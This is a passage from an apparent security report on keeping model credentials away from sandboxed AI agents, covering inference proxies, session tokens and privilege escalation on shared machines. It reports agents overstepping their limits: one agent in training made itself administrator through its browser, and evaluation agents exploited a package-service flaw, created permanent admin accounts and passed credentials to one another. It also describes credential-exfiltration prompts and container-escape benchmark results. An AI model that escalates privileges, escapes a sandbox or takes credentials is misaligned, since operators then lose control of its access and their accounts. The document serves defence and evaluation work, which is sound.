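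The proxy then checks the tools in the request. It accepts the shell tool because the harness will run it in the sandbox, under the sandbox's limits. It would reject a provider's web search or code execution, which run elsewhere. To do this reliably, it must check every place in a request where a tool can appear. Newer versions of Codex list some tools among the conversation items, and until July 2026 Inspect dropped these, leaving the model with no tools. This was inconvenient but safe, whereas a proxy that forwarded whatever it didn't recognise could have let a forbidden tool through.

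The screenshot is in the request, so no server has to download it. Code in the conversation may well contain web addresses, but these are harmless as long as they are only text for the model to read. The proxy needs to check the fields that make a server fetch something. It should also treat references to stored conversations with caution, because it can't check material that isn't in the request. Inspect now refuses requests that continue from an earlier stored response.

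Finally, the proxy checks the request's size, because a very large request could exhaust the proxy's memory or carry out a lot of data at once. But the limit can't be too low, since a harness may resend the whole conversation at every step. Verifiers raised its limit to 24 megabytes in June, according to Prime Intellect's *Verifiers v0.1.15.dev18 Release Notes* (2026). The booking-site request is far below that limit.

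A small request can still use a lot of computation or memory. By default, vLLM lets a single request generate up to 16,384 separate answers, and its developers suggest a limit such as 64 or 128 for public services. They also warn that some specially encoded inputs of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes in memory. The proxy therefore has to limit the work a request causes as well as its length, and keep a running total for the session. Inspect now blocks a model call before sending it if the evaluation has already reached its token or cost limit.

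After these checks, the proxy logs the request and forwards it. The checks don't help if traffic can leave the sandbox by another route. Inspect's example of a sandbox with a proxy had this weakness until August, because programs could ignore the proxy setting and connect directly. The developers fixed it by removing the sandbox's direct network access.

### What the proxy still can't tell

The proxy can't identify which of the sandbox's programs sent a request if all of them can read the same session token. The harness needs the token, and a package that the agent has just installed may be able to read it too. If that package sends a well-formed request for the right model with no forbidden tools, the proxy will treat it like a request from the harness. Cowork's fix has the same limit, since it identifies only the virtual machine that a request came from.

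The purpose of a request is even harder to determine. A request to explain a function in the booking site and a request to write someone's homework can have the same token, model, tools and size. An operator could add a classifier that reads the text and looks for unrelated work, but it would make mistakes, and a coding task can legitimately involve almost any subject. Anthropic notes a related difficulty in investigations, where the log just shows a successful, authorized API call after a hidden instruction has led an agent to send data out.

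Operators also have to update the proxy as providers add functions to the API, because each one may be a new way to reach the internet or store data. The safest policy is to reject every field that the proxy doesn't recognise, but harness updates will then break until somebody reviews the new fields. Operators who can't accept those interruptions will probably forward unknown fields, which allows functions that nobody has reviewed. Running the harness outside the sandbox avoids much of this work, because the operator's own software then writes the requests.

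## How do model credentials come within an agent's reach, and how are they kept out?

The proxy in the booking-site example swaps the session token for the real account key after the request has left the sandbox. This protects the key only if the sandbox doesn't hold another copy, and it often does. This happens more often by accident than by choice, when a developer stores the key where their own programs can find it and later starts an agent in the same place.

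### Where developers keep keys

Developers often keep keys in environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. This keeps the keys out of source code, which colleagues share and sometimes publish, and most software for calling models reads them from there automatically. But a program normally passes a copy of its variables to every program it starts. If the harness has a key in its environment, each command it runs for the agent also receives the key, as does the installation script of any package that the command installs. The harness can remove the key before it starts a command, which is the measure that worked in Goel's experiment.

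Other keys are stored in files. A command-line tool saves a login in the user's home directory so the user doesn't have to enter it every day, and many projects have a local settings file with the keys needed to run them. File permissions can keep other users of the machine away from these files, but not an agent that runs under the developer's own account, because the operating system treats the agent's requests as the developer's.

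A container is an isolated environment whose programs can read only those folders on the host computer that the operator mounts, or makes available inside it. Mounting the whole home directory quickly gives an agent the developer's tools and preferences, but it also exposes the developer's saved logins. Anthropic's deployment guide lists ten kinds of file to leave out or clean up first, including those that hold logins for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Mounting the folder read-only doesn't protect these logins, because an agent that can read a key can use it. The guide suggests copying only the source files that the agent needs.

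In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded a colleague to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the instruction came from the agent's own user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented this, either by blocking the transfer or by keeping the credentials folder out of the agent's reach. All the runs used the same carefully written prompt, so the figure isn't a general success rate.

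Build systems, which automatically test and package code whenever somebody changes it, hold keys because nobody is present to log in. They keep the keys in a secret store and give them to the jobs that need them. An agent that reviews proposed changes is one of these jobs, and on a public project it reads text written by strangers. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agent for GitHub's build system removed secrets from the environment of shell commands but did not isolate its file-reading tool in the same way. Anthropic closed this gap six days after Microsoft reported it.

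Microsoft advises operators to use a separate key for each workflow, so that a leaked key exposes only that workflow's access and the provider's usage records show which workflow it came from. Microsoft also recommends that no workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A review agent that comments on strangers' code needs the first and third, so access to secrets is the one to remove.

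Container images, the packaged files from which containers start, can also hold keys. A developer may include a key so that the container works immediately on any machine, but everyone who can download the image then has the key. Deleting it in a later build step may not remove it, because an image consists of layers and the earlier layer still contains the file. It is safer to supply the credential when the container starts, and to replace any key that has ever been in an image.

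Keys usually end up in logs by accident. A developer turns on detailed logging to find out why a request failed, and the logged request includes the key. An agent investigating an error may also print its own environment variables. Logs tend to stay for months where many colleagues can read them, and the next agent asked to diagnose a failure may read them too. OpenAI advises users of its build-system agent to replace their keys immediately if they suspect that logs or output have exposed one.

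### Cloud machines that need no key

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to hosted models through their clouds, and a machine running in one of these clouds can have its own identity. Software on the machine requests a short-lived token from the metadata service, an internal address that supplies information about the machine, and uses it to call whatever services the identity permits. If these include the hosted models, a program can use them without anyone having stored a key on the machine.

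Developers have good reason to set things up this way, since there is no permanent key to copy into a file, leak in a log or replace every few months, and the cloud provider renews the tokens automatically. For a machine that runs only its owner's software, this is clearly better than a stored key.

In a sandbox, the metadata service creates a form of ambient authority, because any program that can contact it can request a token and use it to call a model. A developer who searches every file and variable and finds no credentials may wrongly conclude that the sandbox has no such access. The token's short life limits what an outsider can do with a stolen copy, but a program still running on the machine can request another.

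A machine may also have permissions left over from an earlier, unrelated use. For example, a team might give a machine access to hosted models for a document-search tool, retire the tool, and later use the machine for coding agents. If nobody removes the permission, each agent inherits it, and because the machine works normally, nothing prompts anyone to check its permissions.

To close this route, the operator can give the agent's machine an identity with no permission to call models, and block the sandbox from reaching the metadata service. The first measure is more dependable because it still works if the second fails. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends minimal permissions for the agent's cloud identity and a proxy for sensitive access. If the agent needs a cloud-hosted model, the proxy can run on a separate machine with an identity that has permission to call the model. NVIDIA's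 OpenShell, software for running agents in sandboxes, supports this for Google's cloud. According to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, OpenShell's gateway can use a Google login or service account to call models for the sandboxes.

### Project settings that load before the user agrees

Coding agents often read settings from the project they are working on. This lets a team store its preferred tools and checks with the code, so everyone who downloads the project gets the same ones. It also means that anyone who can change the project can affect how the agent behaves on other people's computers.

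Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project's contents take effect because Claude Code processed them during startup, before the user had answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code ran a command contained in the project's settings. Anthropic fixed the flaws by having Claude Code wait to process project settings until the user accepts the folder. It advises other developers to treat opening a project as they would a request from the internet.

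In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, report that a project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its model requests. Claude Code began sending these requests, each of which included the user's API key, before the user had said whether they trusted the project. Someone who only wanted to look at an unfamiliar project could therefore lose their key to whoever controlled the new address.

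The researchers reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it two months later by delaying all requests until the user agrees. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected.

The fix protects people who decline to trust a project. As Donenfeld and Vanunu describe it, the fix does not stop a project from redirecting requests after the user has accepted the project, so its effectiveness depends on whether users understand what they are accepting. In an earlier flaw that the same researchers reported, the user saw and accepted the trust prompt, but it didn't explain that the project's own commands would then run without separate approval. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning. Many developers will still click through it, because they think of settings files as information about a project rather than as something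 that can run code, and reviewers seldom check these files as carefully as code.

A stolen API key can give access to a team's files as well as to a model. Anthropic groups API keys into workspaces, and uploaded files belong to the workspace, not to the key that uploaded them. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that one key gave access to files other developers in the workspace had uploaded with their own keys. Whoever held the key could also delete those files or use up the team's credits. A team can limit this by giving each project its own workspace, so that a key from one project can't be used to access another project's files.

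### Keeping the key outside the sandbox

If the harness had held only a session token, the redirected requests would have given away a credential with a short life and few permissions. The main remedy combines such a token with an inference proxy. A full version works like this:

1. The operator stores the account key outside the sandbox, where only the proxy can use it.
2. When a run starts, a launcher outside the sandbox asks the proxy for a session token. The proxy records which run the token belongs to, which model and functions it permits, how much it may spend and when it expires.
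3. The launcher puts the token in the sandbox and sets the harness to send its model requests to the proxy.
4. The harness sends a request with the token. The proxy checks the request against the recorded limits and forwards it with the account key in place of the token.
5. When the answer comes back, the proxy subtracts the cost from the run's budget, logs the exchange and returns the answer to the harness.
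6. When the run ends, the launcher cancels the token. If the launcher crashes first, the token expires at its set time.

Limits on a token's budget, model, functions and lifetime each stop something the others allow. A small budget still lets someone ask a restricted model one dangerous question, so the token has to specify the permitted model. A limit on the model still allows file uploads, so the token also has to specify the permitted functions. Expiry ends access through a forgotten token, such as one in an old log, even if some of its budget is left.

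Short-lived tokens are harder to use for long tasks. An agent that works for six hours needs several one-hour tokens. If the sandbox holds a permanent credential for requesting them, anyone who steals it can obtain new tokens indefinitely, and the short expiry gives very little protection. The launcher should therefore renew the token from outside the sandbox, after checking that the run is still active.

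### Anthropic, NVIDIA and OpenAI compared

The three companies' published designs all keep the account key away from the agent, but they differ in how much they restrict the remaining connection.

Anthropic's deployment guide describes a pattern operators can build from, in which one proxy holds the keys for all the agents. It gives two ways to direct traffic to the proxy. Changing the harness's API address redirects only its model requests, which the proxy can then read. A general proxy setting covers other web traffic too, but the proxy then has to decrypt requests before it can add a key. The malicious project in Donenfeld and Vanunu's test changed the API address, so an operator who relies on that address should prevent projects from overriding it.

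NVIDIA's OpenShell has more limits built in. Programs in the sandbox send model requests to a local address. A router there removes any key they supplied, adds the real one and replaces the requested model with the one the operator chose. It also rejects request types that aren't on its list. If the operator changes the key or the model, running sandboxes use the new setting within about five seconds, so replacing a leaked key doesn't interrupt the agents' work. But the choice of model applies to every sandbox connected to the same gateway, so a team that wants different models for different tasks needs more than one gateway. NVIDIA describes a default time limit of 60 seconds per request, but no budget or expiry date for the access as a whole.

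OpenShell also allows direct connections to a model provider, bypassing the router, if the operator's network rules permit them. For these connections, and for services other than models, NVIDIA's *Providers* describes a different protection. The agent's environment contains a placeholder for each key, and a proxy substitutes the real key as the request leaves. Someone who copies the placeholder can't use it elsewhere. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the substitution. If it recognises a placeholder but can't replace it, it rejects the request.

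When a user starts a well-known agent such as Claude Code or Codex, OpenShell can find the user's API key and set up access with it automatically. The agent gets a placeholder instead of the key, but requests made with the placeholder have the same permissions as the key. If a developer's personal key gives access to every model in the account, hiding the key from the agent doesn't reduce that access.

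The third design runs Codex in GitHub's build system. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, users should store the API key in GitHub's secret store, and the action then passes it to a proxy on the build machine. The proxy forwards one type of request and rejects everything else, according to OpenAI's *codex-responses-api-proxy*. This filter blocks file storage but doesn't cover choices made inside a permitted request, such as which model to use. Because the proxy and the agent share a machine, the action by default removes administrator rights before Codex starts, so that Codex can't read the key from the proxy's memory. The action can't remove these rights on Windows, where OpenAI requires users to select a mode named "unsafe".

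| | Anthropic's guide | OpenShell's local address | Codex action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the account key sits | With the operator's proxy | With the gateway | With a proxy on the build machine |
| Limit on the model | Up to the operator | One model per gateway | None described for the proxy |
| Limit on functions | Up to the operator | Listed request types | One request type |
| Budget and expiry | Up to the operator | None described | None described |

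None of these designs provides the complete session token from the six steps, though Cowork's session token comes closer. An operator using OpenShell or the Codex action would have to set a budget elsewhere, most simply by using a separate account key with a spending cap at the provider.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes another approach, for developers who connect their own environments to OpenAI's agent service. It uses two keys. The developer's application key, which can start sessions and request inference, stays outside the environment. The agent's code can read the second key, which is inside the environment, but that key only permits connecting an environment to the service. This is possible because the code in the environment executes the agent's work and doesn't need to call the model itself. Where that is true, a key without inference rights is better than a well-limited session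 token, because a thief could still use a stolen token for inference up to its limit.

### Three weeks with a key, or one hour with a token

The financial loss from an unrestricted key is at most the maximum spending rate multiplied by the time until someone revokes the key. The loss from a session token is at most its budget or the maximum spending rate multiplied by the token's lifetime, whichever is smaller.

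METR (2026) reports that an attacker used a stolen key for public models for three weeks and consumed credits worth about 600,000 dollars. That is just under 1,200 dollars an hour, a plausible rate of spending on a stolen key. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, and there was no way to put a spending limit on that kind of key.

Suppose a thief can spend at most $1,200 an hour and the operator notices after 21 days. Suppose also that an ordinary run of the agent costs about $10, so the operator gives each one-hour token a budget of $25.

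| Credential | Calculation | Greatest charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted key, revoked after 21 days | 504 hours × $1,200 | $604,800 |
| One-hour token without a budget | 1 hour × $1,200 | $1,200 |
| One-hour token with a $25 budget | Budget reached after 75 seconds | $25 |
| A new $25 token every hour, all of them stolen, for 21 days | 504 tokens × $25 | $12,600 |

Expiry alone cuts the loss by a factor of about 500, and the budget cuts it by a further factor of 48. The budget also makes theft easier to notice. A thief who spends the 25 dollars in just over a minute leaves nothing for the agent, so the run fails and somebody will probably ask why.

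The last row covers the case where the flaw that exposed the first token remains, so the thief can take later tokens too. With 40 agents running at all hours, the possible loss over three weeks is 40 × $12,600, or $504,000, which is not far below the loss from the unrestricted key. The whole account therefore needs a spending limit in addition to the budget for each token. An account cap of $2,000 a day would limit the total loss to $42,000 over 21 days.

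These figures assume that the proxy enforces budgets exactly. If it subtracts the cost of a request only when the answer arrives, a thief can send 100 requests at once while the budget still appears untouched. At one dollar each, they would cost 100 dollars instead of 25. The proxy can prevent this by reserving the highest possible cost of each request before forwarding it and returning the unused part afterwards.

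The calculation covers only money, but METR also sorts its keys by the harm they could do. It considers keys for public models less sensitive, and places stricter controls on keys for unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards. The stolen key was one of the less sensitive ones, so this separation probably prevented a much worse outcome.

### A hidden key still works

The proxy hides the key but still lets sandboxed code use it. NVIDIA states that code in any of the gateway's sandboxes can call the local inference address. Similarly, OpenAI mentions as a convenience that once the Codex action has run with a key, later scripts in the same job can also call Codex.

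The objection is correct, but proxy access that works only inside one sandbox is worth much less to a thief than a key, which is easy to sell. If the proxy accepts connections only from the sandbox, a program can use the model only while it runs there. An operator who exposes the proxy to the internet loses much of this advantage, because the session token then works from any computer until it expires.

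It would help if the proxy could accept requests only from the harness and refuse those from everything else in the sandbox. In *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026), a promotional page, NVIDIA says that OpenShell's network rules can restrict an approved destination to a particular program. This would stop a newly installed package from contacting a model provider directly, but NVIDIA doesn't describe the same restriction for the local inference address. Even where the restriction applies, another program may be able to start the approved one and make the request through it, which is the confused deputy problem again.

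The proxy is also a more valuable target than any of the sandboxes it serves. Suppose a company runs 200 sandboxes, each with its own key. An attacker who breaks into one sandbox gets one key. If all 200 use a single proxy instead, an attacker who breaks into the proxy can use the account they share and may be able to read every conversation, including the source code in it. Cowork's first proxy did fail in practice, although it omitted a check and didn't leak a key.

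Protecting and updating one proxy is more realistic than protecting 200 environments that are designed to run unchecked code. The proxy runs no code written by the agent, so an attacker has fewer ways in than they would have in a sandbox. It can also be small, like OpenAI's, which makes it easier to review. Operators can use established software too. Anthropic's guide suggests Envoy, a widely used proxy with a built-in function for adding credentials.

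These replies depend on the operator also restricting the proxy's own key, since otherwise only the session tokens are limited. Using several proxies, each with a capped key for one team or one class of model, reduces what a single break-in can expose. How a proxy fails also matters. OpenShell fails safely by rejecting unresolved placeholders. In METR's case, an application's login check silently stopped working and left the machine that held the key open to the internet.

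Inconvenience is perhaps the most persistent problem. Too small a budget ends a long task before it finishes, and a token for one model annoys a developer who wants to try another. Someone in a hurry may paste a full account key into the sandbox, and the proxy will no longer protect anything. Operators can make this less likely by setting budgets from measured usage and making it quick to request more. They can also block direct connections to the provider, so a pasted key doesn't work from inside the sandbox. The key could still leak and work elsewhere, so the operator would need to replace it.

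### What official guidance asks for

Government advice in 2026 supports most of this design in general terms. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CyberScoop reports that the agencies want each agent to have a verified, cryptographically secured identity and use short-lived credentials. They also want a person to approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers to decide which actions those are.

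An agent with its own identity is easier to control than one that borrows a developer's login. The operator can see in the logs which agent made a request, and can cut it off without locking out the developer. Anthropic, which recommends the six-agency guidance, considers it unsettled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user with that user's permissions, and suspects the answer is a mixture. For model access, a separate identity is usually preferable, because a user's login often gives access to far more than one task requires.

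*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), the text of the joint guidance, also advises organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, or whether they could use a less risky tool or stop doing the task. This is the strongest measure available for protecting credentials, because an ordinary script that renames files does not need a model key.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, has also published its own advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC recommends giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time, using temporary credentials where possible and withdrawing elevated access when a task is complete. Withdrawing access gives more protection than expiry alone, because a one-hour token issued for a five-minute task would otherwise remain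 usable for another 55 minutes.

In August the NCSC added more specific advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, each agent should have a distinct identity and only the credentials its task requires. The NCSC also recommends keeping an agent's execution environment separate from the inference service where possible. An operator can do this by running the harness outside the sandbox, or at least by putting a proxy between the sandbox and the inference service. The agency warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them, which is a reason to keep valuable keys out of the sandbox even when its limits appear sound.

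Under this advice, the operator decides how long a "short-lived" credential lasts and how much a task may spend. That is reasonable for guidance that covers every kind of organisation, since a suitable budget for a coding agent could be far too large for an agent that sorts email. But an operator could follow the advice on identity and lifetime and still issue a one-hour token with no spending limit, which would risk 1,200 dollars instead of 25 in the earlier example.

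## How does privilege escalation on a shared machine lead to model access?

A proxy and a session token can keep an agent away from its operator's account key. But many agents run on shared machines, such as a research team's server, where other users often have their own model keys. Only the operating system's user permissions keep the agent from using these keys. An agent that gains the permissions of another user or an administrator may be able to reach a model that its operator never connected it to.

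### What separates users on a Linux machine

Most servers run Linux. Its kernel, the core program that controls access to files, memory and hardware, labels each running program with the account that started it. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel checks that account against the file's permissions, which are set separately for the file's owner, one group of accounts and everyone else. Groups let people share some files without sharing an account. For example, a team might let its group read and write a project folder but let only the owner of each key file read that file.

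The administrator account, root, is exempt from almost all of these checks. A program running as root can read every user's files, inspect the memory of other programs, change the machine's network rules and start programs under anyone's account. File permissions therefore protect a key from other ordinary users but not from root.

An agent started from a developer's own account can read the developer's key files, because accounts don't separate programs that run under the same account. It can usually read the environment variables of the developer's other programs too. Some Linux systems stop one program from inspecting another's memory even within an account, but the agent can still read the files. To separate the agent from the developer, the operator needs a second account or a sandbox.

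Some resources on a Linux machine don't belong to any account. An inference proxy that listens on a local network address normally accepts connections from every user of the machine, because the address identifies the computer, not the user. The same is true of a cloud machine's metadata service. By default, users can also see one another's running commands, including any keys typed in them.

In these cases, an agent can use somebody else's model access without escalation. An operator who requires session tokens at the proxy and blocks the metadata service still has to make sure programs receive their keys in protected files.

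### Higher permissions and other users' permissions

Security engineers call an escalation vertical when an ordinary user gains root's permissions, and horizontal when one user gains those of another user at the same level. Vertical escalation includes the horizontal kind, since root can act as any user. But for model access, a horizontal escalation can do just as much harm. An agent that gains the permissions of the only user allowed to use a restricted model can use that model without root. It may also attract less attention, because the requests come from that user's account and use that user's key.

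Even with root access, a program can use a model only if the machine holds a working credential or connection. Besides making escalation harder, an operator can therefore keep fewer credentials and connections on the machine, which still helps if escalation succeeds.

A program can be root inside its container and still have few permissions on the host computer. Its permissions on the host depend on how the operator configured the container, and several of the most common weaknesses are mistakes in that configuration.

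### Common weaknesses and their correct settings

To save time, teams often use one login for everyone on a machine, including the agent. File permissions then can't keep the agent from reading anyone's keys, and the logs can't show who did what. Each person and each agent should have a separate account, with home folders closed to other users. Some older Linux systems let everyone read new home folders by default, so the folder permissions are worth checking on a machine that has been in use for years.

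Administrator rights are harder to limit. Linux can let an ordinary user run chosen commands as root, and many cloud machines come with an account that can run any command this way without a password. This makes it easy for an agent to install software, but it also makes the agent an administrator in practice. The operator should install the software beforehand and give the agent's account no administrator rights. Allowing even one command as root is often riskier than it looks, because many programs, including text editors and package installers, can start other programs, which then also run as root. Linux also divides root's powers into about 40 permissions, called capabilities, and a few are nearly as powerful as root.

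Access to the container service is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like an administrator right. Docker, the most widely used container software, relies on a background service that normally runs as root. Anyone who can send it instructions can have it start a container with access to the host's files. A user may have this power just by belonging to a particular group. The operator should keep the agent's account out of that group and the service's connection out of the sandbox. An agent that has to build containers can use a container service that runs under an ordinary account, or a separate virtual machine that holds no one's keys.

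Mounting a host folder in a container creates a security risk when the agent can write to the folder and programs on the host act on its contents. If the folder holds the host's system settings, for instance, code in the container can change what the host runs as root. An operator should mount only the project folder, and make it read-only if the agent doesn't need to change its contents.

Even when the project folder is mounted correctly, an agent can gain model access if a researcher runs a script that the agent has edited. The script runs with the researcher's permissions, so it can access their model key. The researcher can avoid this by running the agent's code in a sandbox without a key, or at least by reading the code before running it.

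A shared cache has a similar effect. A team may keep one cache of downloaded packages so that its computers don't have to fetch them again. If the agent can write to it, a colleague who later installs a package may run the agent's code under their own account. The operator can give the agent a separate cache. If the team needs a shared cache, only a trusted service should be able to write to it, and the installation tools should check each package against a checksum (a short code computed from the genuine file) that the agent can't alter.

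Background services, such as those that make backups or run nightly tests, often run as root to avoid permission errors. A flaw in one of these services can let any user whose files or requests it handles act as root. Each service should have its own account, with access only to the files it needs. A service that runs tests rarely needs root, and it needs a model key only if the tests call a model.

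A program that the agent uses directly can also have too many permissions. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to give a social media post a particular time, although the page offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges and used them to make itself an administrator. Nobody had attacked the system or asked the agent to gain these rights. The agent received a reward for completing the task, which can make such behaviour more common. Running the browser as an ordinary user would have removed this path.

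### Four researchers and one agent on a virtual machine

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and David share a virtual machine with a coding agent. Each researcher has a separate account and keeps a model key in a file that only they can read. All four keys work for public models, and David's also works for an unreleased model he is testing. The agent has its own account and a session token for a small, cheap model.

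If the operator has configured everything correctly, the agent can use only the small model. The table shows what the agent could gain from each weakness if it were the only one.

| Weakness | Whose model access the agent could gain | Fix | What remains after the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent runs under Ben's account | Ben's | Give the agent its own account | Files that Ben has left open to everyone |
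| All five share one account | Everyone's, including David's | Give each person and the agent an account | Files that anyone has left open to the others |
| The agent can run commands as root | Everyone's, including David's | Remove this right and install tools beforehand | Flaws in the kernel or in programs that run as root |
| The agent can instruct the container service | Everyone's, including David's | Remove access, or run the service under an ordinary account | Whatever that ordinary account can read |
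| The agent's container can write to the host's system settings | Everyone's, including David's | Mount only the project folder | Project scripts that the researchers run later |
| The agent can write to the shared package cache | That of anyone who installs an altered package | Give the agent its own cache | Packages that were harmful when the team downloaded them |
| A nightly service runs the agent's tests as root | Everyone's, including David's | Give the service its own account without a key | Whatever else that account can read |

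Ben's account gives access only to public models, so the likely harm is a large bill. Five of the other weaknesses expose the unreleased model, and David can do little about most of them. He may have protected his key file perfectly, but somebody else decides whether the agent can use the container service. The same weaknesses would also let Ana use David's model.

Every row of the table has an entry in the last column, so the team should consider moving David's key to another machine. If he uses the unreleased model only from there, the weaknesses in the table expose public models at most. However, David would have to move his work between machines, and he may eventually copy the key back to save time.

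As a compromise, David could use one-hour tokens on the shared machine. If he needs the unreleased model for two hours a week, a usable token is there for 2 of 168 hours, or just over 1 percent of the time. This protects well against an intruder with brief access, but much less well against an agent that stays root all week, because the agent will still be there when David requests his next token.

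### How well models exploit these weaknesses

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models can find and use such weaknesses without help. They cite a 2024 case in which OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured container service during an evaluation and used it to read protected files.

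The SandboxEscapeBench benchmark places an AI agent in a container that has a deliberate weakness and runs inside a virtual machine. The agent, which usually runs as root, is told to retrieve a line of text from a file outside the container, but not what the weakness is. An attempt succeeds only if the agent submits the exact text. If the agent gets out of the container, the virtual machine still separates it from the researchers' own systems.

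All 18 tasks are based on publicly known weaknesses. Four concern Kubernetes and related software, which manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the settings and software that run individual containers, and six concern the kernel. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need, and two others checked the ratings. The easiest tasks should take a specialist less than ten minutes, and the hardest should take one to two hours.

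The large models did very well on the six tasks at levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve configuration mistakes such as access to the container service, a writable folder of host settings or overly broad administrator rights. At level 3, where most of the seven tasks involve known flaws in the kernel or container software, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 percent of runs. Neither solved any of the five tasks at levels 4 and 5, which include complex kernel flaws.

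Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49 percent of its runs, or 44 out of 90 with five runs of each task. Fourteen of those successes were at level 3, so it must have succeeded in all 30 runs at the two easiest levels. (The paper later gives an overall rate of 56 percent for the same model, which is too high to be consistent with the results by level.) Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try many times.

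Smaller models did much worse, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18 percent of runs. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 percent, compared with 50 percent for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened the newer model's skills as an agent, but refusals could also explain part of the difference. GPT-5.2 stopped working early in 92 percent of its failed runs, and nearly half of all its runs contained wording that resembled a refusal, so its score may understate what it can do.

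The benchmark doesn't show how often a real sandbox would fail, because the researchers added the weaknesses themselves, told the agents to escape and had nobody watching for intrusions. But given its results, it is risky to assume that an agent won't notice a mistake in the settings. During development, models also found four paths that the researchers hadn't planned. Two of these used publicly known default logins for the virtual machine, which the researchers had left within reach even though they specialize in sandbox security.

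The apparent limit at level 3 did not last. Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with a budget 40 times as large, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 runs, which implies a success rate of about 84 percent. In all 14, the sandbox stopped responding after the agent damaged it. In real use, such a crash would cut off the agent and probably alert the operator.

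SandboxEscapeBench contains only known weaknesses, so it can't measure whether agents can find and use new ones. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI found and used flaws that nobody had reported before.

### The package service that accepted a false token

OpenAI's evaluation sandboxes had no direct internet access, so the agents in them got software packages from OpenAI's own installation of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Many sandboxes shared one Artifactory credential, which was supposed to give them only ordinary access.

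Artifactory issues tokens that list the holder's permissions. Each token carries a signature, which Artifactory computes from the token's contents and a secret key. If somebody changes the permissions, the signature no longer matches, so a service that checks it will reject the token. OpenAI reports that an old function for renewing tokens accepted a token that claimed administrator permissions but had an invalid signature, and issued a valid administrator token in return.

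On 26 June 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation exploited this flaw and became administrators of the package service. One agent then created a permanent administrator account, and others used the access to run their own commands inside the service. OpenAI's staff discovered the intrusion on 5 July, after the service stopped working. The intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, which made the incident widely known, happened later in July and involved separate flaws.

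The shared credential made the problem worse by giving every agent a starting point and letting agents leave files for one another, which they used to exchange techniques and credentials. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) concludes that operators should assume agents will find and use any resource they can reach.

OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes, blocked the faulty function and limited the requests that agents could make. JFrog's security advisories include a flaw that matches OpenAI's description and was fixed in Artifactory 7.146.27. They also include the opposite mistake. In versions before 7.133.11, Artifactory checked a token's signature and issuer but not whether its permissions covered the request.

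OpenAI's account of this escalation doesn't mention any agent gaining model access. Administrator rights over a package service don't include a model key. But if an inference proxy had the same flaw, an agent could gain model access directly by turning a session token for a small model into one for any model the proxy serves. The session token described earlier avoids this danger because its limits are stored in the proxy's records, so editing the token can't change them.

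Package services can also lead to model access through the software they supply to other machines. In July, agents used another flaw to store their own container image in Artifactory's cache under a trusted image's name. Any machine that then requested the trusted image could have run the agents' image instead, with whatever credentials that machine held. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. JFrog rates the flaw as medium severity, which may be reasonable for an average installation but seems too low for a cache that supplies many machines.

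An intruder can still use stolen credentials after a flaw is repaired. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache anyone could read. They used it to make a new administrator token, then obtained further tokens, including some for the service that stores OpenAI's secrets. After an administrator account is compromised, the operator therefore has to replace the signing keys, remove unknown accounts and clear the caches, as well as install the update.

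JFrog says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". That phrase can't refer to the events of 26 June, because OpenAI's staff took nine days to discover them. A fast update is valuable, but it limits the damage only after somebody notices the flaw.

Organisations that run Artifactory themselves also have to install each update, whereas JFrog updates its cloud customers' systems. This has recently been a lot of work, as JFrog lists 43 Artifactory advisories from 27 July to 28 August 2026, compared with eight in all of 2024. The increase probably reflects a more thorough search for flaws, partly by AI models, rather than a sudden decline in the software's quality.

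The last of the 43 concerns a critical flaw that could give someone administrator access without a login. Attackers are reportedly already exploiting it, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). An operator who last updated in July is therefore still at risk. Where agents need only a fixed set of packages, it's safer to install them in the sandbox beforehand than to connect the sandbox to a package service.

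### SharedRoot in Claude Cowork

A personal computer with an agent on it is a more familiar kind of shared machine. On 23 July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI disclosed a weakness in Claude Cowork that it named SharedRoot. Its researchers connected one folder to Cowork on a Mac, and the agent could read and change files far outside that folder. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* traces this to two causes.

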